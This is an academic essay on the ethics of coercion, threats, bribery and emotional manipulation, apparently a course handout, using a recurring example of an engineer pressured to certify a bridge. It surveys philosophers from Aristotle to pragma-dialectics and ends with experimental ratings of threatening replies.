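Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the leading defence of a moralized baseline. It holds that a proposal is coercive if it would make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that it would violate her rights. Whether the proposal actually coerces her also depends on whether she has any reasonable alternative to giving in, which is another moral question. For example, a threat to cut off your arm may entitle you to damage someone's car, but a threat to trample your flowers doesn't entitle you to kill anyone.

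Wertheimer's account explains the slave case without appealing to the slave's preferences. The drowning swimmer has no reasonable alternative to paying, so whether the boatman coerces her depends on whether he had a duty to rescue her. The account also allows employers to tell people to do their jobs or leave. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) also treats some threats as permissible and looks for what distinguishes them from the objectionable ones.

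Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects that a moralized baseline gets the explanation backwards. People argue about whether capitalists coerce workers who must choose between low wages and starvation because they think coercion would be an objection to capitalism. If coercion means violating rights, they must first decide whether capitalism is just, and Zimmerman asks "at that point who would care?" He thinks coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, so a definition should show how it does that. He also uses Daniel Lyons's example of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, but the threat still seems coercive.

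Zimmerman's baseline is the situation the recipient would be in if the proposer had not actively prevented her from reaching it. Suppose an employer offers a destitute woman on an island work for a pittance. Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive if the employer has also stopped anyone from building the boats that would let her leave. This describes the employer well, but as the Encyclopedia observes, the coercion seems to lie in preventing the boats from being built rather than in the offer of work.

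Frankfurt also started from a baseline. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another handout from the same course, explains that he compared the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. With this baseline, withholding a benefit can still be a threat if the recipient depends on the proposer for it, needs it to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair price. The swimmer could meet all three conditions.

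But Frankfurt became better known for the stricter requirement that a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire that the victim cannot resist and does not want to act on. On this view, someone who hands over her wallet because this is more sensible than taking a beating has made a choice, however unwelcome, and remains responsible for it. Frankfurt's example of coercion is a man so terrified of bees that he obeys anyone who threatens him with a sting, although he knows that obeying is worse than being stung. An offer can coerce in the same way, as when a man who is ashamed of wanting to be famous cannot turn down an offer of fame.

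Frankfurt concluded that the source of the pressure makes no difference to the victim's freedom. He imagined a man at a fork in the road who cannot resist the desire to avoid an avalanche on the left-hand path. In one version, someone on the hillside will start the avalanche if he goes left, and in the other it will happen naturally. Frankfurt may well be right that the man is equally free in both, but only in the first does he have someone to complain about. If we want to know how people may influence one another, a theory of the victim's will alone leaves out the person who influenced him.

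In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that coercion takes options away from its victim and also subjects her will to someone else's. This explains why a threat can be an insult even when it removes only one option among many. It also fits the engineer who reasons calmly about her savings and her rent, because her employer has still decided what the answer will be. But this account isn't yet enough to determine which attempts to direct another person's choice are acceptable, since a regulator who fines careless engineers also wants to control what they do.

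### Threats and warnings

A speaker can control a consequence without threatening it, so asking who controls the consequence is not enough to distinguish a threat from a warning. A teacher who tells an idle student that he will fail controls his mark and hopes the news will make him work. If she would fail him anyway because his essays are bad, it seems wrong to say that she has threatened him.

Nozick explored the difference between threats and warnings through an employer who tells his workers that he will close the factory if they vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if he would rather stay open with a union than close, but commits himself to closing in order to frighten them. He is also making a threat if he doesn't care either way and has decided to close only to influence the vote. He is giving a warning if he would close a unionized factory whether or not he told them,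 because it would not be worth his trouble, and he tells them so that they know. The disputed case is an employer who would close for the same reason but tells the workers only because he hopes it will defeat the union.

Nozick's treatment of the teacher suggests that this employer is also giving a warning, because he isn't closing the factory to make a union less attractive. His critics can reply that he made the announcement for the same reason as an employer who threatens. A useful test is whether the speaker would bring about the consequence even if nobody could learn of it in time to be influenced, and this employer would. His workers need to know what he intends. But workers often can't tell whether an employer is warning or threatening them, and one who is threatening them has a strong incentive to present the threat as a warning. Legislators have a similar difficulty. *The Crime of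 Self‐Solicitation* (2015) argues that a law against making some threats would in effect criminalize some warnings too, which would be unjust.

A union that announces a strike over pay is making a threat, because it controls whether the strike happens and intends it to make low wages expensive. But the company is not normally entitled to the union members' labour on terms they reject, so on Wertheimer's account the threat isn't coercive. Telling an independent arbitrator that the members will strike unless he rules in their favour is quite different. The company is free to consider what a strike would cost, but the arbitrator's job is to decide what the workers are owed under the agreement, which doesn't depend on how angry they would be to lose.

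Doctors sometimes say that they will stop treating a patient who won't cooperate. A doctor is warning his patient if he says he will stop prescribing a drug unless she has monthly blood tests, provided that the drug is dangerous without them and he would do the same with anyone who missed them. If he says he will drop her unless she joins his drug trial, he is threatening her. Many cases are mixed. A doctor might turn away unvaccinated families partly to protect the babies in his waiting room and partly to make vaccination hard to refuse. This counts as a threat, because Nozick's third condition requires only that worsening the alternative be *part* of the doctor's reason. Whether the threat is acceptable depends on what he owes his patients, and it is surely worse if there is no other doctor nearby.

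A speaker who passes on someone else's threat may be giving a warning, but saying that other people will do the harm can still be a threat. In *State v. Cashman* (1966), an American court considered people who had tried to frighten someone out of testifying. The court held that it made no difference that unnamed friends might carry out the threatened harm, because friends would hardly risk committing crimes on the speakers' behalf unless they had agreed to it. The threat was therefore not a "mere warning or prediction as to matters outside the control of the respondents".

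Suppose, by contrast, that the engineer's secretary overhears the employer planning to dismiss the engineer, and tells her so that she can prepare. That is a warning, and a kind one. Now suppose the director who wants the bridge open has also heard of the plan. He didn't suggest it and couldn't prevent it, but he mentions it to the engineer every time she hesitates. Technically he is only warning her, since he will not bring the dismissal about. Yet he is using it to get her signature, just as her employer is. A rule that prohibited only threats would allow him to keep doing this.

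### Bribes

A bribe normally leaves the recipient better off. A director who bribes an engineer with a promotion takes nothing from her, and she can refuse and keep the job she has. Some philosophers accept that offers can coerce. In Joel Feinberg's example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment a poor woman's child needs to survive, on the condition that she has sex with him. But a bribe is wrong even when it is small and easy to refuse, so coercion can't explain in general why bribery is wrong.

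The people with the most cause to complain about a bribe are usually not party to it. Drivers rely on an engineer to certify a bridge only if its welds are sound, so a director who pays her to approve it regardless wrongs them. Offering her a promotion for taking on a harder job wrongs nobody, because no one else has a claim on whether she accepts. A fee for assessing bridges is also harmless if she receives it whatever she decides, but it is a bribe if she receives it only for approving them.

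An engineer who takes a bribe to approve a bridge has sold a judgment she should have made on the merits. Even if the bridge is sound, drivers cannot rely on her approval any more than if she had given it under threat.

If she demands money to certify a bridge she already knows is safe, her proposal resembles the boatman's. By Wertheimer's standard she is threatening the contractor, because he is entitled to an honest certificate without paying extra. Her proposal looks like an offer because he gets the certificate sooner by paying.

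Sometimes it is unclear whether a proposal is a threat or a bribe. Suppose the engineer's employer has paid everyone a bonus each December for ten years, though no contract requires it, and this year he says she will get hers only if she signs. He is threatening to take her bonus away if we compare his proposal with what usually happens, but offering her a gift if we compare it with what he owes her. The answer affects whether she has a complaint against him, but drivers don't need to know it, because her signature depends on the bonus either way.

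### Dismissal, promotion and prosecution

The employer's threat of dismissal meets all of Nozick's conditions if the engineer signs because of it. It is probably also coercive by Wertheimer's standard, even where the law lets employers dismiss people for almost any reason. As blackmail shows, a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act is legitimate. Kiener notes that some moralized theories condemn threatening to report a criminal unless he enrols in a clinical trial, because the report has no proper connection with the demand. Similarly, an employer can properly dismiss an engineer for refusing to inspect the bridge, but not for honestly reporting that it is unsafe.

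It is less clear whether the employer has coerced her. On Wertheimer's account, the threat coerces her only if she is entitled to give in, and her salary can hardly entitle her to certify a bridge that she thinks will kill people. On Frankfurt's, it coerces her only if she can't resist her fear. So she may well remain responsible for signing. But even if she ought to have stood up to the employer, his threat was not legitimate.

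Hardly anyone would say that the offer of promotion coerces her. She is even less likely to escape blame for accepting it than for giving in to the threat of dismissal, since most people are reluctant to excuse someone for yielding to temptation, however strong. Yet the offer corrupts the certificate in the same way as the threat.

The regulator prosecutes partly to make false certificates less attractive, so by Nozick's test it is making a threat. But the engineer has no right to issue a false certificate with impunity, so on Wertheimer's account the threat isn't coercive. The lawyer's warning about prosecution seems harmless, but it could be misused. If the lawyer described the prison sentence only when the engineer was inclined to sign, the engineer might become afraid to certify a sound bridge.

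### Pressure without a threat

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) calls the tradition that follows Nozick the "pressure" approach, because it explains coercion by how threats put pressure on a person's will. But much pressure involves no threat, and Anderson's entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation. John Stuart Mill took a broader view. In *On Liberty*, he wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that social stigma often did more than legal penalties to silence people.

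Family members who need a kidney can put someone under enormous pressure without proposing to do anything. A woman whose husband needs one may see no morally acceptable way to refuse him. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as coercion, and it isn't obvious that the answer would help her. Her husband's need is a good reason to donate, and he may have told her only the truth about it. If he asked in a wrongful way, the wrong has to do with what he did to her feelings. Similarly, a contractor who weeps in an engineer's office has made no threat or offer, and he has no power over what will happen to him if she refuses.

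## Emotional appeals and manipulation

Anyone who objects to the weeping contractor's visit must object either to his tears or to how he uses them. But tears can be an honest response to bad news, and a listener who feels nothing may have missed something.

### What emotions can tell someone

Near the start of the *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle complains that moving a juror to anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler just before using it. He then spends much of the second book explaining how to arouse these emotions. Scholars still argue about how the two fit together, but his definitions of the emotions help explain this. He defines fear as pain that comes from imagining a destructive or painful evil ahead, pity as pain at an evil that strikes someone who doesn't deserve it, and anger as a desire for revenge after an undeserved slight.

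Each of these emotions involves a view of the facts, which may be right or wrong. If a contractor lost his money by cheating his suppliers, there is less reason to pity him. So a speaker who shows that a danger is real both frightens his listeners and gives them grounds for fear.

Fear can also help someone take a known risk seriously. Suppose the engineer calculates that the bridge has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing during its lifetime. She can copy that number into a form without thinking about who will be on the bridge. If someone makes her picture a school bus on it, she may realize that she has been treating one in a thousand as zero. Her estimate of the risk hasn't changed, but she now gives it closer to its proper weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the Golden Rule. People who appeal to it invite someone to imagine being on the receiving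 end of what she is about to do, and it is hard to believe that they are all manipulating her, even when they appeal more to feelings than to facts.

### The fittingness test

An emotion is fitting if its object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear, for example, is fitting if its object is dangerous. D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish an emotion's shape from its size. Fear of a harmless spider has the wrong shape, and terror at a slight risk has the wrong size. They also warn against confusing whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is morally right to feel it, since a cruel joke may still be funny.

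An emotion can fit its object and still be irrelevant to the decision, so a test for persuaders must also require relevance. An emotional appeal passes the fittingness test if facts that bear on the question warrant both the emotion and its intensity. Suppose a contractor appeals to an inspector's pity because he will be ruined if his welds are rejected. He may have done nothing to deserve ruin, and strong pity for him is fitting, but his appeal fails the test because his ruin has no bearing on whether the welds are sound. An appeal to fear of a collapse would pass if the inspector had found cracks.

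Proportion is the hardest part to apply, because nobody knows exactly how frightened a person should be of a one in a thousand chance. But we can compare one fear with another. If an engineer is more afraid of a bridge after seeing a photograph than after reading that its risk is ten times higher, at least one of those fears is out of proportion.

The test also leaves out how an emotion affects someone's thinking. A person with every reason to be terrified may add up figures badly because she is terrified. Nor does the test cover the speaker's purpose, which could be bad even if the speaker arouses the right amount of fear. Philosophers have tried to account for these further faults in emotional appeals with theories of manipulation.

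### Bypassing reason

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes what he takes to be the dominant theory, that a manipulator always bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. The clearest examples are fanciful. In one from Alfred Mele, a dean wants a lecturer called Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists to bypass her reasoning and brainwash her into having the values of a workaholic.

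Ordinary manipulators rarely bypass a person's reason completely. A guilt trip, for example, works only on someone who can understand what she is supposed to have done wrong. The Encyclopedia points out that if bypassing reason completely were required, none of its ten everyday examples would count as manipulation.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but this includes too much. It would count a man as manipulative for wearing a suit to a job interview, because he hopes to make an impression with something that is hardly evidence of how he usually dresses, let alone how he works. Defenders could widen "reason" to include responding to emotional appeals, but they would then have to say which appeals count as rational, which is close to what the theory was meant to explain. The fittingness test supplies part of the answer without using the idea of bypassing reason.

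Some recent versions drop the idea of bypassing. According to the Encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator needs his victim to reason. The manipulator interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Like Raz's description, this fits the contractor's tears, but we still need to know which reasons matter, because the engineer also has a reason to be kind.

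### Trickery

On the trickery account, the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions all have ideals, and that manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of them. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or attention that dwells on something barely relevant to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

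*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential. The account appeals to people interested in emotion because it treats an unwarranted fear as the same kind of thing as a false belief, and a guilt trip as a kind of lie about how much guilt is due.

Its defenders disagree about whether the relevant ideals are the influencer's own or objective. Suppose the older colleague sincerely but wrongly believes that the bridge is extremely dangerous, and frightens the engineer more than the facts justify. He isn't manipulating her if his own ideals are the standard, but he may be if the standard is objective. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, places Noggle's view on the influencer's side. That seems the better choice here, because the colleague believes his own warning, unlike Iago, who knows that Othello has no reason to be jealous.

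Nagging is a counterexample on either version. Suppose a teenager asks for a new phone forty times in a week, and his father gives in because he wants some quiet. The father has no false beliefs about phones, and no inappropriate emotion unless exhaustion counts as one. Noggle has since suggested that such pressure works through a different mistake, weakness of will, because the father acts against his better judgment. That is true of some fathers, but others reasonably decide that a peaceful house is worth buying the phone.

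### Pressure short of coercion

On the pressure account, influence lies on a scale, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation somewhere between. Standard examples of manipulation are nagging, sulking, peer pressure and threats to withdraw a friendship. Faden, Beauchamp and King give another example, a patient who takes a drug so as not to upset his doctor. Marcia Baron and Allen Wood have also discussed manipulation of this kind.

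Most of these writers rightly claim only that *some* manipulation is pressure. A man who gaslights his wife, making her doubt her own memory, need not put any pressure on her. Not all pressure is manipulation, either. A woman who tells her husband that she will leave unless he stops drinking puts enormous pressure on him. But if she means it, and would leave because she can't live with his drinking, most people would not say that she is manipulating him. Joel Rudinow tried to deal with such cases by counting pressure as manipulation only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness.

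Baron's *Manipulativeness* examines the manipulative character rather than the manipulative act. Following Aristotle, she treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess and looks for the opposite vice. One candidate is the reserve of a host who can't bring himself to stop a drunk guest from driving home. This explains why the right amount of influence is more than zero. But as the Encyclopedia observes, someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop also goes too far, without being manipulative.

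In *The Problem with Manipulation*, Patricia Greenspan suggests that people who manipulate through emotion typically confront the other person with an implicit threat of discomfort, even if the discomfort would come from that person's own psychology. The engineer can foresee that she will feel guilty for weeks if the contractor loses his firm, and this prospect works like a penalty even though nobody has announced it as one. Greenspan thinks the wrong lies in imposing unfair terms of social exchange, something like price-fixing. She imagines the charity advertisement that says "You can help this child, or you can turn the page" being aimed at one particular reader. That reader could see exactly what the charity was doing and still feel cornered.

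### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the person hasn't noticed and couldn't easily notice. In one of Greenspan's examples, which fits this view, a psychology class trained its behaviourist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the lecture room, apparently by looking attentive only when he stood elsewhere. If he had known what they were doing, he could have dismissed their bored faces as an act.

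Open emotional blackmail is the best counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose the contractor is the engineer's brother, and he says, "Sign, or I will never speak to you again. I know this has nothing to do with the welds. I want you to feel terrible." He hides neither his method nor his aim. Under the working definitions he is making a threat, but not a coercive one if she could bear to lose him. He is also threatening something a brother is usually free to do. Most people would still call it manipulation.

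A defender could say that a manipulator needs to hide only his intentions, or keep them deniable, but the brother has done neither. The defender could also stop calling this manipulation and say that the brother is merely threatening her. That may be tidier, but the engineer would have the same complaint.

Hiding an influence isn't always wrong, either. A friend who tries to cheer someone up by steering the conversation towards the good things in her life would spoil the effect by announcing it. Some framing is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. That doesn't entitle him to choose the order that gets the answer he wants. The Encyclopedia compares a surgeon who does this to a man on a packed subway train, where people can't avoid bumping into each other, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

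Secrecy matters mainly because it stops people from defending themselves. An engineer who knows that a colleague picked out the worst photographs can ask to see the rest. But knowing about a tactic is not always enough. Greenspan describes a visibly agitated administrator who catches a lecturer just before class to get quick approval for something serious. The lecturer eventually recognizes the tactic and stops agreeing on the spot. She is still right to resent it, because she picks up some of the administrator's agitation and has to think despite it.

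### Manipulating with good reasons

The suspicious cases so far have involved a bad reason, a misplaced emotion or a penalty. But Gorin argues that someone can manipulate using only good reasons and sound arguments. He reaches this conclusion by starting with the claim that manipulators bypass or subvert reason, and weakening it each time it fails.

He first considers the claim, taken literally, that a manipulator doesn't engage the other person's reasoning at all. A sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious votes is a counterexample, because his plan depends on voters inferring that he is one of them.

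Some manipulators actively interfere with reasoning, as officials do when they frighten the public through a friendly press before introducing a security bill. Others only exploit a flaw that is already there, so active interference doesn't seem necessary for manipulation. In Gorin's example, Dr. Rasmussin has a ninety-year-old patient who insists on an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. Without putting her into any disturbed state of mind, he gets her to "refuse" it by telling her truthfully that 10 percent of patients die from it, rather than that 90 percent survive.

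On the next version, a manipulator stops someone's reasoning from doing its job, which is to help her get what she wants. This covers Dr. Rasmussin, whose patient wanted every chance of living longer, but not James, who will inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God. James presents him with the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence, and Jacques thinks them over carefully and kills himself. James isn't covered because Jacques's reasoning did its job, given what Jacques already believed.

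One can reply that reasoning has a broader purpose, which is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. Claudia Mills holds a similar view, that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But she also says that manipulators care about whether a reason works, not whether it is good. Gorin notices that these two claims are in tension, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

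Gorin thinks the people in his final two cases are manipulators, although neither leads anyone's reasoning astray. In the first, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. To earn your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the second, a candidate who cares only about global warming runs on whatever else is popular, argues well for it, and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies may also be the right ones.

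One could reply that the candidate did mislead the voters. They took her arguments as a guide to how she would spend her time, and most of them opposed the environmental policies she then pursued aggressively. The inspector with forty welds misled the engineer in much the same way, using only true results. This reply is fairly strong against the example of the candidate but weaker against that of the man who planned to lie, since he gave good advice and was honest for two months. Someone could insist that he was only *preparing* to manipulate you. Gorin would answer that if you found his diary, you would feel manipulated about those two months, not just about the lie he never told.

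Another approach, taken by Michael Klenk, is to accept the cases and look for the fault in the speaker's attitude. In the Encyclopedia's summary, a manipulator is careless about whether his method reveals reasons to the other person. The candidate seems to fit, since she would have argued for bad policies if the polls had favoured them. The liar doesn't fit so well, because he has to take great care that his advice is good.

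Suppose an inspector gives the engineer honest reports on nineteen bridges so that she will believe him about the twentieth. If Gorin is right, the inspector was manipulating her from the start. Her nineteen certificates are still sound, and the drivers who rely on them have no complaint. But she has a grievance because of his motive, and everyone has a reason to check the twentieth report.

### When good reasons are an insult

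A speaker can also wrong someone by giving her good reasons, even when he means well. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker offers them because he distrusts the other person's judgment, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make. For example, a woman is thinking of leaving a law firm to train as a nurse. Before she has looked into it, her father sends her a table of nurses' salaries, an article about night shifts, and the cost of her mortgage. Every figure is correct and relevant, but she may still feel that he has taken the decision out of her hands, or at least that he doubts she would have thought of the mortgage.

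In a later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai holds that interference that would be wrong from a stranger can be acceptable from a friend, because of their shared history and mutual trust. He adds that friends can overstep too.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that giving reasons can wrong someone but holds that the wrong lies in acting against her will. On that view, the father presumably would not have wronged his daughter if she had asked for the figures, even if he thought little of her judgment. Galley (2026) replies in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that the objectionable features of Tsai's examples come from circumstances outside the method of rational persuasion. He is more worried about people who don't bother to argue. In his example, a professor meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. The professor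 has a lecture's worth of evidence with him but decides that she is a lost cause and says nothing, which is surely also an insult.

Galley is probably right that the father's figures are innocent in themselves. But so is most content, and the engineer needs to know how people may use it. Suppose the inspector sits beside her, reads out each measurement and tells her what to conclude before she can turn the page. Bondy (2024) suggests that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is in the special sense of interfering in someone's inquiry for the good of that inquiry. This fits the inspector better than ordinary paternalism does, because he isn't looking after her welfare. The drivers also have a stake in her inquiry, because the town asks for an engineer's signature to get a second opinion, and it doesn't get one if the inspector has done her thinking for her.

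### Changing the tears

Whether the contractor manipulated the engineer depends on details the original story left out. Suppose first that he came only to tell her he was closing his firm, and broke down as he said it. Her pity is appropriate, but she still shouldn't let it affect her decision about the certificate. It would be harsh to call him a manipulator, since he wasn't trying to get anything.

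Now suppose he came to get her signature and rehearsed the tears in his car. His ruin is as real as before, so her pity is still fitting, and a simple version of the trickery account gives little reason to object. Its defenders can reply that he is deliberately keeping her attention on his troubles and off the figures. That seems to be the right objection, and it applies equally to a man who weeps sincerely and has noticed that his tears help.

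If he has another large contract waiting, he is also deceiving her, and her pity no longer fits his situation. If he tells her that the whole town will know who ruined him, he has moved from tears to pressure.

If a ruined man weeps before a council that is deciding whether to give him an emergency loan, his ruin is relevant to the decision, and a councillor who feels nothing may be misjudging it. Sincere tears are legitimate there. Rehearsed tears are still a performance, but they concern something relevant, and the council can check his accounts.

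### Changing the photographs

*Normative ethics, conversion, and pictures as tools of moral persuasion* offers a qualified defence of activists who use pictures, against the worry that pictures distort judgment. Galley counts a picture as a reason when both sides understand that the speaker is presenting it as evidence. Opinions differ more about particular cases. Regina Rini argues in *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion* (2018) that looking at foetal ultrasound images can be a form of moral persuasion. Kelland and Macleod (2015), in *When is it legitimate to use images in moral arguments?*, accept the general practice of using images but treat the use of foetal images in anti-abortion campaigns as illegitimate.

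In the most favorable case, the colleague openly shows the engineer photographs of the collapsed bridge and truthfully tells her that it had the same design as the new one. Her fear is then about the right thing, but whether it is proportionate depends on how often bridges of this design collapse, which the photographs don't show. If one in two thousand has fallen, the photographs will probably frighten her too much, and if two hundred have, they may not frighten her enough. He can correct this by telling her the rate. If he knows it and withholds it because it is low, he is doing what the inspector did with his five good welds.

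Suppose instead that the bridge in the pictures had a different design, and he admits it. He may only want to remind her what a certificate is for before she signs one. That is acceptable if it makes her check more carefully, but not if it makes her refuse to sign whatever the checks show. If he instead lets her assume that the designs were the same, he is tricking her.

He could also leave the design alone and hide the influence, by hanging the pictures in the corridor outside her office a month before the inspection and never mentioning them. She might grow uneasy about the bridge without knowing why, and nothing would prompt her to ask what design it was or how many others were still standing.

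Finally, suppose his openness, the matching design and the number are all restored, but he wants the bridge to fail because his son's firm would get the repairs. By Gorin's argument, he may now be manipulating her. She would be right to be angry when she found out, and she would want to check whether he had made anything up. If he hadn't, she would have the same evidence about the bridge as before, and she would still have to take it into account.

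## Threats as fallacies and the rules of discussion

Some philosophers look for the line between persuasion and pressure in the rules of a discussion rather than in any single statement. They ask whether the people involved can still say what they think, question what others say and expect an answer. For example, a colleague with a selfish motive can show an engineer photographs of a collapsed bridge and still let her ask how many similar bridges are standing. But if her employer has threatened to dismiss her for raising any more doubts, she probably won't ask.

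Logic textbooks list the threat as a fallacy, called *argumentum ad baculum*, or argument to the stick. *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy* (Walton, 2014) quotes a definition of it as the "appeal to force to cause the acceptance of some conclusion". Yet many threats seem to contain no mistake in reasoning, and much of this work began with that puzzle.

### A threat as an argument

Wreen (1988), in *Admit No Force But Argument*, reconstructs threats as arguments with two premises and a conclusion about what someone ought to do. The employer's threat then looks like this:

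1. If you refuse to sign, you will lose your job.
2. Losing your job would be bad for you.
3. So you ought to sign.

This may be good advice. The "ought" is one of self-interest, and the premises support it unless the engineer has a better job waiting or would go to prison for signing. They give much less support to the claim that she *morally* ought to sign, so Wreen thinks we can't assess such an argument until we know which "ought" it contains. The premises never guarantee the conclusion, and their support for it varies from case to case. A bully who threatens to punch someone unless he picks up a piece of paper has usually given him a strong argument, but not if that person is Bruce Lee, who could easily defend himself.

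If the conclusion were instead "So the bridge is safe", both premises could still be true, but they would give it no support.

"This bridge should be certified" can mean either that certifying it would be wise or that it meets the standard, so the two conclusions are easy to confuse. Charles Kielkopf noticed this ambiguity in a dispute about lifting sanctions on Zimbabwe-Rhodesia, where African and Arab governments threatened reprisals against Britain and the United States. The threats were relevant to what the two governments should do, but not to whether their own conditions for lifting the sanctions had been met. Wreen objects that Kielkopf explains this with an obscure notion of "prescriptive meaning". Wreen may be right, but the distinction is still useful to an engineer, who certifies only that a bridge meets the standard.

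### Whether it is a fallacy

John Woods and Douglas Walton surveyed the textbooks in 1976 and concluded that none had explained why appeals to force are fallacious. According to Walton, they thought many such appeals were reasonable as prudential arguments, which concern what is in someone's interest. Wreen went further and denied that there is any general fallacy of appealing to force. He ended his article by warning readers that their subscriptions to the journal would lapse if they didn't believe him. The joke works because a lapsed subscription would give readers a reason to do something about it, but hardly a reason to agree with Wreen.

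Levi (1999), in *The Fallacy of Treating the Ad Baculum as a Fallacy*, rejects Wreen's reconstructions. He holds that people make threats in place of arguments, to end further argument, so a threat isn't a bad argument. This seems a more accurate account of what an employer is doing when he says "Sign or you're out", since he would get what he wants even if the engineer signed without being persuaded.

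Another difficulty for the textbooks is that a fallacy is supposed to look better than it is, but a threat can't frighten anyone who doesn't recognize it as a threat. *Beliefs, Commitments, and Ad Baculum Arguments* (2022) suggests that a threat usually deceives people other than the one threatened. In a textbook example, a lobbyist tells a senator that he surely supports a cut in inheritance tax, since he wouldn't want the press to learn about his donations from the Ku Klux Klan. The senator announces his support, though he isn't persuaded that the cut is a good idea. Voters who respect him and don't know about the threat then take his support as evidence in favor of the cut. The article calls this "argument laundering".

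Drivers who trust a certificate that an engineer signed under threat are in the same position as the voters. The explanation works well wherever someone's agreement influences other people. It works less well for two neighbours arguing alone over a barking dog, one of whom threatens to hurt the dog if the other keeps denying that it barks. Nobody else will hear him concede, yet she has plainly stopped him from arguing.

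Walton's own solution is to ask what kind of conversation people are having. Unions and managers threaten each other during pay talks, and both sides regard this as normal. The same threat would be out of place in a conversation meant to find out whether a claim is true. On this approach, a speaker commits a fallacy when she switches from inquiry to negotiation without the other person's agreement.

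Robert Kimball argued in 2006 that this account explains mild threats well but malicious ones badly, since a threat of torture is unacceptable in any conversation. He thought we should look at the speaker's character and whether she respects the other person. *The Fallaciousness of Threats* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) lists his four conditions for a threat to be even possibly legitimate. The speaker must have good reasons to think the threat will work, must use the smallest threat that will do, must have good reasons for what she wants the other person to accept, and must have good reasons to believe that argument would fail.

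Walton and Macagno reply that judging a person's character and intentions is beyond the tools of argument analysis. They also think the conditions are too strict for bargaining, where people often want something without having reasons the other side should share. But the conditions seem too lenient about verdicts. An employer with excellent test results and a stubborn engineer could satisfy all four conditions by threatening her with a mild reprimand. He would treat her less badly than an employer who threatened dismissal, but the town would still lack her independent opinion.

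### The freedom rule

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed the most systematic set of rules for argument in their theory of pragma-dialectics. It describes an ideal "critical discussion", in which two people try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. They first make the disagreement clear, then agree on starting points, then argue, and finally decide whether the defence has succeeded. In this theory, any move that breaks a rule of the discussion counts as a fallacy, even if it involves no error of logic.

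In *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) give the first of the ten rules, the freedom rule, as "Discussants may not prevent each other from advancing standpoints or calling standpoints into question". People can't resolve a disagreement they can't state. The rule prohibits threats that silence someone, personal attacks meant to discredit a speaker, pleas for pity that pressure him, and declarations that some view is taboo or beyond question.

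Brandt's club obviously breaks this rule, since it punishes members for what they say about socialized medicine. The engineer's employer is a less obvious case. He breaks the rule if he tells her not to mention the cracks again. But he might let her talk about them as long as she likes, and dismiss her only if she refuses to sign. She can then advance any view and doubt any other, so one might say that he has left her free to argue.

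In that case the relevance rule applies instead. It allows people to defend a standpoint only with argumentation that bears on it, and a threat of dismissal doesn't bear on whether the bridge is safe. A pragma-dialectician can therefore object to both threats, for different reasons, as long as the employer and the engineer are supposed to be settling a question on its merits. The rules don't condemn every threat. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2015) says that a parent who threatens to punish a disobedient child may be acting properly.

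### How reasonable people find threats

Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen, Bert Meuffels and their colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge arguments by similar standards. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) describes the experiments on the freedom rule. Dutch pupils, most of them 17 years old, each read 48 short dialogues in which one person stated a view and another replied. The reply broke the rule in 36 dialogues and followed it in the other 12. The pupils rated every reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), and the researchers let them decide what "reasonable" meant.

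In one dialogue, someone proposes distributing methadone in a quiet part of Amsterdam, and the other person warns him that he may soon need false teeth if he tries to get the proposal passed. In another, someone about to marry prefers not to hold property jointly, and the other person replies that they needn't share a bedroom either. Van Eemeren and Garssen report the following average ratings.

| Kind of reply | Rating | Rating of comparable replies that broke no rule |
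|---|---|---|
| Threat of physical harm | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Threat of other harm | 2.91 | 5.64 |
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Indirect threat | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |

The first two rows come from one study and the next two from another with different dialogues, so the small difference between physical and direct threats means little. The large differences within each study are more informative. Participants clearly rejected open threats but rated indirect ones only slightly below the midpoint of 4.

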